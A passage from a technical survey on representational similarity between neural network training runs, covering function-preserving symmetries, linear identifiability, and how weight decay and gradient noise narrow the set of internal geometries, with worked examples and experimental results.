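where a positive score means that the signs differ. Both formulas give 1 for (1, −1) and −1 for (1, 1), so they agree on all the training data. They are different functions, however, and at (0, 0) they give opposite answers. Their hidden layers differ as well. Networks that use x₂ − x₁ put (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the same point, whereas networks that use x₁ + x₂ merge the other two inputs. The Gram matrices of solutions from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated.

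The networks compared so far differ in function as well as geometry, but a stronger demonstration keeps the function fixed. Theiss and colleagues took a solution from one family, added a neuron from the other family with an output weight of zero, duplicated that neuron and scaled up both copies. The essential part of the geometry stayed nearly uncorrelated with the other family's, but the auxiliary part matched it almost perfectly and dominated the total. The resulting network computed one function but had a Gram matrix typical of another. They built these wider networks by hand, so the example shows what is possible but not what training tends to produce.

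### Why wider networks have more freedom

A wider layer can have any geometry available to a narrower one, since the additional neurons can stay at zero. They can also add new tables or change the weights of existing ones. Theiss and colleagues measured the resulting freedom by fixing a reference Gram matrix, such as one from a brain recording, and asking how high and how low a network's correlation with it could go without changing the function. They proved that for ReLU and similar activation functions, this range grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the test inputs, the activation function and the reference, but not on what the network computes.

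The limit can be as wide as a correlation allows. If no test input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights permitted), then some network computing the chosen function comes arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 with any reference, and another comes arbitrarily close to −1. This condition normally holds when there are no more test inputs than input dimensions, as with a few hundred photographs of many thousands of pixels each. With P test inputs, the full range is certain to be available once the layer has

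P(P − 1)/2 − 1

neurons more than the function needs. For ten inputs that is 44 neurons, but for 1,024 inputs it is 523,775, far more than any ordinary layer contains. The theorem doesn't rule out a wide range at smaller widths. Still, a large test set leaves much less certainty that every geometry is within reach.

The result is also limited to a single hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue contains every way for two networks to compute the same function. The full set of ways is known in some cases. Zhao and colleagues report that for networks using tanh, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, swaps and sign changes account for all of them under certain conditions. Deep ReLU networks can have additional hidden symmetries, so there may be more ways to compute the same function than the catalogue implies. Experiments suggest that these symmetries become more common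 with depth and less common with width.

Networks can also differ inside because of symmetries that hold only approximately, or only on realistic inputs. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which some weights are permanently fixed so that, in principle, no two neurons are interchangeable. But real inputs vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. If a neuron has no connection to a certain pixel, its weights on neighbouring pixels that vary along with it can compensate. Two neurons can then trade roles with little effect on the network's output for any input it actually receives, so large families of nearly equivalent solutions remain. These near-symmetries may matter more in practice than exact ones, because retrained networks rarely compute exactly the same function.

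### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

There is also a serious theoretical argument that networks should converge. In 2024 Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that both solve a hard task are likely to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues used the same idea to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for three, and predicting the next word in any kind of text amounts to a very large number of tasks.

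Some controlled evidence supports this. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) used seven geometric tasks and an artificial world of 5,075 cities, much like the one in Yang and Park's experiment. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities in clearly different ways, but networks trained on several tasks at once developed similar arrangements, even when they had no tasks in common.

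Theiss and colleagues reply that the principle is about functions, whereas they describe freedom in how a network implements a function. A harder task may well rule out many functions, but developers usually train larger models for harder tasks, and the additional neurons allow more ways to implement a function. If model size grows with difficulty, the set of possible internals does not have to shrink.

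Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems, which make it easier to see where the two sides differ. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of neurons the layer must actually use for the network to solve the task. A ReLU neuron counts as used if some inputs switch it on and others switch it off, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Suppose that a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns network A's representation into network B's at two successive layers, measured just before ReLU. Then

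share of A's neurons with a one-to-one match in B ≥ m / (number of neurons in A's layer)

Each used neuron puts a bend in the next layer's values at a particular place, and a linear map can't remove or move that bend, so if the two networks still match after it, both must have a neuron that bends there. If a task requires 96 neurons in a layer of 128, at least three-quarters of the layer's neurons are guaranteed to match. If the layer has 1,024 neurons and the task still requires only 96, the guarantee drops to about 9%. The formula therefore reflects Theiss and colleagues' objection.

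A further theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons. If two such networks agree up to a linear map at the last layer, their neurons match at every earlier layer, except for a vanishingly small set of weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real networks are close enough to minimal, and whether training might lead to the exceptional settings.

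The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests. Yamins and Nayebi accept that two networks can have the same set of neurons but different numbers of copies, and that the copies can make their Gram matrices look arbitrarily different. Like Theiss and colleagues, they separate a core geometry that the task determines from the rest, which the task does not determine. The two groups disagree about how much of a trained network belongs to the core, which no theorem can determine.

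For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that the matching applies to ordinary neurons and attention heads, but not to the individual axes of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. This fits the earlier finding that Pythia models from different seeds match only after a rotation.

### When outputs determine the representation

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that in many common models, the outputs determine the final representation up to a linear map, a property called linear identifiability. This is another argument for convergence, and it doesn't require hard tasks or minimal networks.

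The theorem covers models that assign probabilities to a list of labels, such as the possible next words in a text. The model turns the input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and has a vector g(y) of the same length for each label y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Choosing one label y₀ as a reference gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model with functions f′ and g′ gives exactly the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so

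f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Each label gives one such equation. If the difference vectors of M labels are linearly independent, there are enough equations to solve for f(x), and the solution is f(x) = A f′(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input. The independence requirement is called diversity. Language models should meet it easily, because they have tens of thousands of possible next words and f(x) usually has far fewer dimensions.

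Agreement up to a linear map is fairly loose, since it allows the uneven stretching that lowers CKA. The theorem also applies only to the last representation before the output. Researchers don't yet know whether anything similar holds for earlier layers, where they look for most circuits.

The other difficulty is that two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close even when no linear map approximately relates their representations. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same.

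In two dimensions, the label vectors g(y) in their construction point outwards from the centre like the spokes of a wheel, and each input lies near the spoke of its correct label. A second model has the same spokes with the labels in a different order, so "cat" may be next to "ship" instead of "dog". Nielsen and colleagues then lengthened all the spokes. This pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1 in both models, so their outputs become almost the same, but the order of the labels does not change. As the spokes grew from length 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a linear similarity score, which can range from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001.

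The theorem fails here because it relies on the log-probabilities of every label, including those to which the model assigns almost no probability. The difference between one chance in a million and one in a billion is large on a log scale, but it hardly affects the KL divergence or the training loss. Much of the information that would determine the representation is therefore in outputs that training does little to make accurate.

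Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the two runs' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and because the researchers had limited the final representation to two dimensions, which forces ten classes into a crowded ring.

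They also found a condition that guarantees similar representations, using a stricter distance based on how much the differences in log-probability vary. If that distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, measured from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. For a representation with 1,000 dimensions, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.0005. Even the CIFAR-10 models with two-dimensional representations were too far apart for it to apply.

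On a simpler task, labelling points by their angle, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from twenty random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. The wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar final representations. This is consistent with the proof that wider networks have more freedom to differ inside, because the final representation had two dimensions at every width and so had no room for spare neurons. More importantly, the proof is about which solutions exist, and training does not reach them all equally often. A network full of amplified neurons that cancel one another has much larger weights than it needs, and most training procedures penalise large weights.

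## How weight decay narrows the set of solutions

Weight decay is a training rule that continually shrinks a network's weights. In its simplest form, the training program adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a small number λ times the sum of the squared weights. The slope of λw² is 2λw, so each step of gradient descent becomes

new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss + 2λ × old weight)

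Developers use weight decay mainly because it helps networks do well on new data. It also favors settings with smaller weights over others that compute the same function.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, giving abx, and is trained to output x. The squared error is proportional to (1 − ab)². Every pair (a, b) with ab = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01), but the hidden representation ax differs between pairs.

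The starting weights determine which pair an unpenalised run reaches. This is easiest to see for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights change at the rates

da/dt = 2b(1 − ab)

db/dt = 2a(1 − ab)

Both a² and b² therefore grow at the rate 4ab(1 − ab), so a² − b² never changes. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) has a² − b² = 3.99 and ends near (2.06, 0.49), where ab = 1 and a² − b² is still 3.99. A run that starts at (0.1, 2) ends near (0.49, 2.06). When both starting weights are small, a² − b² is also small, so a run that starts at (0.1, 0.05) ends near (1.002, 0.998).

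With weight decay the quantity to minimise is

(1 − ab)² + λ(a² + b²)

For any positive product p = ab, the sum a² + b² is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2p. That leaves (1 − p)² + 2λp, which is lowest at p = 1 − λ. So for λ below 1 the solution is

a² = b² = 1 − λ

With λ = 0.01, the only solutions are (0.995, 0.995) and (−0.995, −0.995). The penalty reduces an endless curve of solutions to these two points, which differ by a sign flip. It also makes the fit slightly worse, since the output is now 0.99x.

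The penalty takes time to work, however. Under gradient flow, a² − b² now shrinks in proportion to e^(−4λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. Starting from (a, b) = (2, 0.1) with λ = 0.01, the product ab is within 1% of its final value by t = 1, but a² − b² takes until about t = 58 to fall by 90%. A network can therefore fit its data long before weight decay removes the effect of its initial weights.

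With one hidden neuron, runs differ only in overall scale, which CKA ignores. This changes if we place two of these networks side by side, one for each coordinate of a two-dimensional input. Without a penalty, one run might end with the hidden representation (2.06x₁, 0.49x₂) and another with (0.49x₁, 2.06x₂). Their outputs are identical, but if the two coordinates vary equally and independently, their CKA is only about 0.11, compared with 1 under weight decay.

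### Linear autoencoders

Shi and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder compresses an input x into a shorter list of numbers, Ex, and reconstructs the input as WEx, where E and W are matrices of weights. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction. It is lowest when the autoencoder keeps the directions along which the inputs vary most, so every optimal solution keeps the same subspace. The encoder can still apply any invertible matrix within that subspace, because the decoder can undo it, so two optimal solutions can differ by a stretch as well as a rotation.

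Gradient flow keeps the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW at its starting value, just as it kept a² − b². Each eigenvalue c of that matrix measures the imbalance along one direction, and training turns it into a squared stretch of

(c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

For c = 3.99 this is 4.23, or 2.06², as in the two-weight network. Two runs with independent random starts have different eigenvalues, so their CKA is below 1 with probability one. The formula does not involve the training data, so although more examples help two runs find the same subspace, they cannot make the stretches equal.

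Weight decay removes the dependence on the start. If vᵢ is the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction that the network keeps, the squared stretch along it becomes

1 − λ/vᵢ

provided that λ is smaller than every vᵢ. With λ = 0.01, a direction with a variance of 1 gets 0.99 and a direction with a variance of 0.02 gets 0.5, so the resulting geometry somewhat favours directions with more variance. Tied weights are an alternative to the penalty. They force the decoder to reuse the encoder's weights (W = Eᵀ), which sets every squared stretch to 1. Small starting weights have approximately the same effect.

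Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on trained linear autoencoders, using tests fixed in advance. Each run drew its own sample of at least 2⁸ (256) training examples, except for some runs trained on the exact distribution, which is equivalent to unlimited data. They compared pairs of runs by neighbour lists, by distances rescaled to the same average, and by CKA, with a mismatch of at most 0.01 required to pass. Without regularisation, none of the 48 pairs passed any of the three tests at any finite sample size, and none of the 500 pairs passed with unlimited data. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from 2¹² (4,096) examples upwards. At those sizes, all the training procedures, including the unregularised one, reliably found the same subspace.

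The theory also predicted how distorted the representations would be. Without a penalty, the median ratio of the largest squared stretch to the smallest was 4.66, against a prediction of 4.67. With weight decay it was 1.0330, against 1.0329. The theory also predicted that the average mismatch between unregularised runs at 65,536 examples would be statistically indistinguishable from the mismatch with unlimited data, but this prediction failed for both distances and CKA. This failure doesn't affect the main contrast, which was as large as it could be.

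Neighbour overlap tolerates many distortions, so the failure on neighbour lists is informative. Shi and colleagues prove that two solutions must agree on an input's k nearest neighbours if the gap between the kth neighbour and the next is large relative to the solutions' difference in stretch. For k = 10, the squared distance to the eleventh neighbour is typically only a few per cent larger than to the tenth, so the guarantee covers typical inputs only when the two runs' stretches agree to within a few per cent.

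Half of the theorem depends on gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps and often uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Both can change EEᵀ − WᵀW during training. Finite steps may even help. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Ziyin and Chuang that stochastic gradient descent with finite steps implicitly penalises large slopes, and that in deep linear networks this selects solutions that match up to a rotation. The weight-decay half describes the lowest points of the penalised loss, so it holds for any training method that reaches one.

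### The smallest weights for a given function

ReLU networks have less freedom to change coordinates, but they can still rescale, duplicate and add neurons. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that as the weight decay strength λ goes to zero, solutions of the penalised problem can approach only the loss-minimising settings with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, which is called minimum-norm selection.

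The networks for |x| from the previous section have these sums, counting constants (biases) as weights:

| Network | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 |
| Neurons swapped | 4 |
| First neuron rescaled by 3 | 11.1 |
| First neuron duplicated, output weights 0.5 each | 4.5 |
| Cancelling pair added | 122 |

The cancelling pair, which distorted the geometry most, has by far the largest weight decay penalty. The duplicated network's penalty can fall back to 4 if each copy has input and output weights of about 0.71. The two copies together then contribute exactly what the single neuron did to the Gram matrix, so this kind of duplication doesn't distort the geometry.

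Theiss and colleagues proved that this holds for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as the neurons at the essential boundaries can supply the function's linear part on their own. Neurons at dispensable boundaries add to the sum of squares but contribute nothing to the function, so they disappear. Each remaining neuron adds the least to the sum of squares, for the same output, when its input weights (including its bias) and its output weights have the same length. As a result, the weight of an essential boundary in the Gram matrix equals the size of the bend it puts in the function.

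The one remaining freedom is which side of its boundary each neuron is active on. A bend could come from neurons facing one way, the other way, or some of each. The function's linear part limits how the bends can divide between the two directions. The function |x| has no linear part, so the two directions must balance exactly and the geometry is unique.

Theiss and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the general case. Each essential boundary is assigned a vector, which is the size of its bend times the unit vector of input weights and bias that defines the boundary. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one division is possible, and all minimum-norm networks that compute the function have the same Gram matrix at every sufficient width. With several outputs, the bend is a vector and each product is a matrix, but the condition is otherwise the same. This result is strong because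 the range of possible geometries grows with width without minimum-norm selection.

The condition is also hard to meet for some networks. With one output and d inputs, the vectors have d + 1 entries, so at most d + 1 of them can be independent. A function of a single number with three or more bends therefore never meets the condition, although its geometry might still be unique. The limit is much higher for networks with thousands of inputs.

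All six types of XOR solution meet the condition, so each function has one minimum-norm geometry. But changing the sign of every input weight on x₁, and of every output weight, turns |x₂ − x₁| − 1 into 1 − |x₁ + x₂|, which also solves the task. This change leaves the sum of squared weights the same, so weight decay penalizes both solutions equally. Two retrained networks could therefore still end in opposite families with nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices.

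### Ties that weight decay does not break

A developer chooses the training data but not the function the network learns, so the best penalised solution may not be unique even if every function has a unique geometry. For networks with two layers of weights, uniqueness depends on details such as the number of outputs and whether the penalty covers the biases.

The simplest case is a network with one input, one output, no biases and m hidden neurons. For this case, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) calculates the dimension of the set of best solutions, meaning the number of independent ways to move around inside it. For sufficiently wide networks, the dimension is 2m − 2 without an ℓ2 penalty and m − 2 with one. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the penalty reduces the dimension from 1,998 to 998, which still seems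 to leave plenty of room for training runs to reach different solutions.

None of the remaining freedom affects the geometry. Their formula fixes the sum of the squared input weights separately for the neurons that respond to positive inputs and for those that respond to negative inputs. The Gram matrix depends only on these two sums, and the 998 dimensions are just different ways to divide them among duplicate neurons.

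With more inputs, or with biases, solutions that really differ can tie for best. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, rewrote the penalised problem as a convex one, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. They found that all the best solutions make the same predictions on the training data, and that the directions of their input weights all come from one fixed list. But there can be more than one way to combine those directions. Once a network has more neurons than training examples, any two best solutions are connected by a continuous path of equally good ones.

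One of their examples has just two training points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with a target of 1. When the penalty is very weak, one solution uses a single neuron with an input weight of zero and a bias of 1, so it outputs 1 everywhere. Another uses one neuron for each training point:

f(x) = ReLU((1 − √3x)/4) + ReLU((1 + √3x)/4)

Both functions equal 1 at the two training points, and with balanced weights both have a sum of squares of 2, but at x = 0 the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.5. The first network's hidden layer maps the two inputs to the same point, while the second's maps them to perpendicular vectors. Any weighted mixture of the two functions is equally good.

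This tie depends on the exact position of the points. If they move out to ±1.75, the solution with two neurons has the smaller sum of squares, about 1.98. If they move in to ±1.70, the constant solution does. Kim and colleagues conjecture that a randomly drawn dataset has no chance of producing a tie of this kind. Even if they are right, near-ties would be a problem for reproducibility. Two runs on slightly different samples, one at ±1.70 and the other at ±1.75, would each have a single best solution, but the two solutions would have completely different geometry. And when the sums of squares of two solutions differ by less than 1%, a training run could easily settle on the slightly worse one.

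For any number of training points from two upwards, Kim and colleagues construct datasets with one-dimensional inputs and infinitely many minimum-norm solutions. In an example with five points and ten neurons, gradient descent found different minimum-norm solutions. Boursier and Flammarion had proved in 2023 that the minimum-norm function is unique for one-dimensional inputs if the penalty covers the biases and the network has a skip connection, meaning an unpenalised linear path from input to output. Kim and colleagues show that uniqueness can fail when any one of these three conditions is missing, for example when the inputs have two dimensions instead of one.

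### Several outputs

Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) proved in *A New Neural Kernel Regime* that if the penalty does not cover the biases, ties between solutions are common with a single output but almost never occur with several. Their theorem covers networks with one input, an unpenalized skip connection and enough neurons. In this setting, the penalty on a function is the total amount by which its slope changes.

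For example, suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, so the slope changes by 1 at two places, for a total of 2. A function that stays flat until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 passes through the same points. Its slope changes once, by 2, so the total and the penalty are the same. The penalties stay equal if the points move slightly, because they are equal whenever two successive changes of slope have the same sign.

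Suppose the same network has a second output that must pass through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). The penalty at each bend is now the length of a vector that lists the change in slope for every output. Connecting the points with straight lines requires slope changes of (1, 1) at x = 1 and (1, −1) at x = 2, for a total penalty of √2 + √2, or about 2.83. If the first output instead bent only at x = 1.5, the two outputs would need separate bends, for a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Sharing the bends gives a lower penalty, which breaks the tie between the two solutions for the first output.

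Nakhleh and colleagues prove that with two or more outputs, joining the data points with straight lines is the only minimum-norm solution unless two successive changes of slope, as vectors, point in exactly the same direction. If the points and labels come from a continuous distribution, this exception has probability zero. The result doesn't require the outputs to be related to one another.

This result is promising for models with many outputs, but it makes only the function unique, not the weights. A neuron can switch to the other side of its boundary because the unpenalized skip connection can supply the linear term this requires. The switch does not increase the weight decay penalty, but it changes the Gram matrix, so two runs could learn exactly the same function and still have different geometry. For inputs with more than one dimension, Nakhleh and colleagues have only approximate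 results.

### Strong decay and the choice of optimiser

Too strong a penalty removes structure the network would otherwise learn. In the two-weight network, any λ of 1 or more makes a = b = 0 the best choice, because the penalty then outweighs any improvement in fit. The linear autoencoder drops every direction whose variance is below λ, so structure that varies little across the training data is lost first as λ increases.

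Eshima and Yamada proved a similar result for wide ReLU networks whose output is divided by a scaling factor α that grows with width. If the penalty coefficient shrinks more slowly than 1/α as the network widens, then once the network is wide enough, the only optimal solution is for all weights to be zero. Two networks whose weights are all zero have identical internal structure, so agreement between runs doesn't always mean that training succeeded.

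Their experiments show that the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, also matters. They trained networks to predict the drag on sailing yachts from hull shape. The weights collapsed to zero when the theory predicted they would with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with Adam or AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight separately.

This is probably because weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights only for plain gradient descent. Adam divides each slope by a running estimate of its typical size, which also rescales the penalty if it is part of the loss. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, so it does not minimise the loss plus λ times the sum of squares. Eshima and Yamada leave a full explanation to future work. Theorems about the penalised loss do not automatically apply to these optimisers, which developers of language models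 widely use.

### Solutions that training actually reaches

Most of the results above describe the lowest point of the penalised loss, but training may stop somewhere else. Some effects of weight decay hold at any point where the slopes of the penalised loss are zero. In the two-weight network, every such point has a² = b². Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, prove that at such points in deep networks, the layers have weights of equal overall size and the weight matrices tend to use few independent directions. So weight decay can remove the freedom to shift scale between layers even when training doesn't reach the best solution.

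Weight decay makes the best solutions much harder to find, because it rules out most of the solutions that fit the data. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies how wide a ReLU network must be before nearly every region of its weight space contains a best penalised solution and no inferior points where training could settle. For n training examples with d input dimensions, a width of roughly the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Without weight decay, a width of about n/d is enough to make regions with such inferior points rare.

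They also proved that the huge width is sometimes necessary. If all the training inputs are at right angles to one another, each neuron responds to the same set of examples throughout training. A best solution needs neurons with two particular response patterns, and the network has them only if they were present by chance at the start. For a sufficiently weak penalty, the probability of reaching a best solution is at most

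m × 2^(−n*)

where m is the number of neurons and n* is the number of positive or negative targets, whichever is larger. With 100 examples and no targets of zero, n* is at least 50, so even a million neurons have less than one chance in a billion. Inputs at right angles are an extreme case, but in experiments with random data, solutions of minimum cost were also rare across regions until the network was about as wide as the theory requires.

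Training runs can agree even when they miss the best solution. Boursier and colleagues construct a family of datasets for which small starting weights lead, with high probability and at any width of two or more neurons, to a network whose active neurons all point in one direction. This network is not a best solution, but the data determine the direction, so runs with this outcome learn the same function and, apart from duplicate neurons, the same hidden representation. Their agreement comes from the small starting weights rather than from reaching the global minimum of the penalised loss.

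With large starting weights, the delay in the two-weight example becomes much longer. Boursier and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons on five-dimensional data from this family, with λ = 10⁻⁵. The networks fitted their data after about a thousand passes, but their hidden weights still pointed in many directions. The number of directions fell towards that of the minimum-norm solution only after about ten million passes. A developer who stopped training once the fit was good would have had a network that weight decay had barely affected.

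## Regularisation and agreement between runs in trained networks

The theorems about weight decay mostly concern small or linear networks, or training that continues until the penalised loss is minimised. Ordinary networks are deeper, and developers stop training them much sooner, so only experiments can show whether weight decay makes their internal structure more similar between runs. Shi and colleagues ran two experiments on image classifiers, and recorded their predictions and success thresholds in advance.

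### Image classifiers with a linear readout

The networks learned to sort small pictures from CIFAR-5m, a collection of about five million images, into ten classes. Most of each network was an ordinary convolutional classifier that turned a picture into a list of 256 numbers, h. A readout then applied two weight matrices with no ReLU between them:

u = Mh

y = Wu

Here u and y have nine entries each, and y determines the scores of the ten classes. The matrix W can undo any invertible change to u, so, as in a linear autoencoder, the task does not determine the geometry of u.

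Shi and colleagues trained the readout with no weight decay, with weight decay on M and W, or with starting weights ten times smaller than usual. For each method, they trained 96 separate pairs of runs on 25,000 images and another 96 pairs on 250,000. The two runs in a pair had different starting weights, training images, data order and augmentation. A pair passed if the mismatch in the hidden coordinates u was no larger than the largest mismatch in the outputs y among 24 pairs of pilot runs.

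With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs at 250,000 images met the pass mark for agreement on distances rescaled to the same average, on centred kernel alignment (CKA) and on neighbour lists. Without weight decay, 65 pairs passed on distances and 73 on CKA. With small starting weights, 82 passed on distances and 86 on CKA, which was too few to count as reliable agreement. No pair passed under any method at 25,000 images, but the pass mark was unsuitable for that size because the pilot runs had used 100,000 images.

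Several predictions failed. The researchers had expected small starting weights to make agreement reliable and to give a pass rate within ten percentage points of that under weight decay, but the gap on distances was about 15 points. They had also expected neighbour lists to disagree without weight decay, but all 96 pairs passed at 250,000 images. The neighbour test was very loose. The pilot outputs had disagreed so much that a pair could pass by sharing only 16% of its ten nearest neighbours, and even the outputs of two unregularised runs shared 19% on average. Exchanging one run's readout coordinates for another's, with the function held fixed, changed only 2–6% of the neighbours. The neighbour test therefore mostly measured differences between the learned functions, and its result is weak evidence for or against agreement in the readout's geometry.

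In the distance test, the average mismatch without weight decay was 0.2050, also close to the threshold of 0.2073. Under a slightly stricter threshold of 0.2030, also fixed in advance, 39 unregularised pairs passed, compared with 58 from small starting weights and all 96 with weight decay. The advantage of weight decay is robust, but the pass rate without it depends heavily on the threshold.

Without weight decay, the distance mismatch was larger in u than in the outputs y in every pair of runs, by a median of 0.020. Weight decay reduced this excess to almost exactly zero, while small starting weights reduced it only to 0.016. But the excess without weight decay was only about a tenth of the total mismatch. The rest was present in the outputs too, because two runs on different images learn somewhat different functions, and weight decay on the readout did not change that.

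### Why small starting weights were not enough

Small starting weights work in the linear theory because gradient flow preserves the balance between layers. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary training does not preserve this balance. With momentum and no weight decay, the size of the imbalance, MMᵀ − WᵀW, grew about ninefold. From small starting weights, it grew about 700-fold, to nearly the same final level. With weight decay, it shrank by more than half.

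A second experiment, with 4,352 new runs, used a separate pass mark for each training method and dataset size. All 96 pairs with weight decay now passed on distances and neighbour lists at both sizes. Without weight decay, none passed on distances at 25,000 images and five passed at 250,000. An alternative pass mark changed the result, so the researchers make no firm claim about this case.

In the new runs, the final imbalance also had almost no relation to the initial one. When the researchers replaced momentum in the readout with a close approximation of gradient flow, the imbalance contributed only about a fifth as much to the distance mismatch. Plain gradient steps of ordinary size disturbed the balance slightly more than momentum did, so momentum was not the only cause.

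Weight decay did not help on every measure. At 250,000 images, the CKA mismatch was still larger in u than in y in all 96 pairs. The experiments varied weight decay only in the readout, so they do not show how it affects the layers that produce h, which make up most of the network.

### Selection by gradient noise

If ordinary training steps can disturb the balance between layers, they might also push it in a consistent direction. To a first approximation, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on small random batches is equivalent to gradient flow on a modified loss:

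loss + (step size / 4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

The two-weight network from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose its targets are x + e, where e is random noise, and both x and e have a variance of 1. When ab = 1 the remaining error on each example is e, so the slopes for a and b are −2ebx and −2eax. Their average squared length is

4(a² + b²)

This is proportional to the weight decay penalty, so gradient noise favours a = b even without weight decay. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an equivalent network. Each run quickly reached the curve ab = 1, then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

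*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that gradient noise alone can produce shared representations in deep linear networks. The two networks may differ in width and depth, and may receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs. At any minimum of the modified loss, in the limit of small steps, every layer of one network has the same geometry as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. Almost all minima of the ordinary loss lack this property.

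The theorem requires the targets to be a linear function of the inputs plus noise independent of the inputs. If the errors depend on the input, the representations need not match. This condition is demanding because real networks make larger errors on some inputs than on others. The theorem also describes the minima of the modified loss and does not prove that training reaches them.

Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders on random batches of 16 examples without weight decay. The typical ratio of the largest squared stretch to the smallest was 1.19 with SGD and 1.54 with Adam, compared with 4.66 under near-exact gradient flow. Only 12 of 500 pairs trained with SGD passed the distance test, while 322 passed on CKA. For Adam, the counts were 0 and 172. Random batches, perhaps helped by larger steps, removed most of the distortion, but not enough for reliable agreement.

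Adding weight decay does not simply strengthen this selection. Ziyin and Chuang observe that gradient noise balances the gradients on either side of a neuron, whereas weight decay balances the weights, and that the two aims often conflict. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derived the compromise for any two layers of a ReLU network:

step size × (G₁ − G₂) = 4λ × (N₁ − N₂)

G is a layer's average squared batch gradient, and N is its sum of squared weights. Without weight decay, the two layers must have equal G, and as the step size goes to zero, they must have equal N. Between these limits, the solution is a compromise that depends on the ratio of step size to weight decay. Retraining with the same settings leaves this compromise unchanged, but changing either setting could change the internal geometry even if the network learns the same function.

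### A network that learns to do nothing

Arditi and colleagues studied this competition in a task that looks trivial. The network receives a list of 16 numbers and must return it unchanged, but the training targets contain random noise. It has two layers, each of which adds its output to its input:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Setting all the weights to zero solves the task. So does any invertible first layer I + W₁, as long as the second layer undoes it. The network can therefore return its input perfectly even when the first layer distorts it.

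When the noise was equally strong in every direction, SGD without weight decay produced first layers that were very nearly rotations or reflections. Runs from 16 seeds therefore had almost the same geometry but different axes. Weight decay brought all of them close to the zero-weight solution, so they agreed on the axes as well. This works here because the penalty applies to W₁ rather than to I + W₁, and a rotation away from I makes W₁ larger.

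With noise of unequal strength, the two forces chose different solutions. Gradient noise alone stretches each direction by

(noise variance in that direction)^(1/4)

so a direction with 16 times the noise variance of another gets twice the stretch. Weight decay on its own would make every stretch equal to 1. With both, the stretch lies in between and reaches 1 at no finite strength of weight decay. For a noise variance of 4, gradient noise alone gives a stretch of 1.41. Their formula gives about 1.31 when the weight decay coefficient equals the coefficient of the noise term, and about 1.11 when it is ten times larger. The trained networks closely matched the predictions.

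The noise coefficient is the step size times the number of dimensions, divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size therefore halves the influence of the noise and moves the geometry towards the one that weight decay promotes. Two developers who use the same data and weight decay could end up with different internal geometry because one has more memory and uses larger batches.

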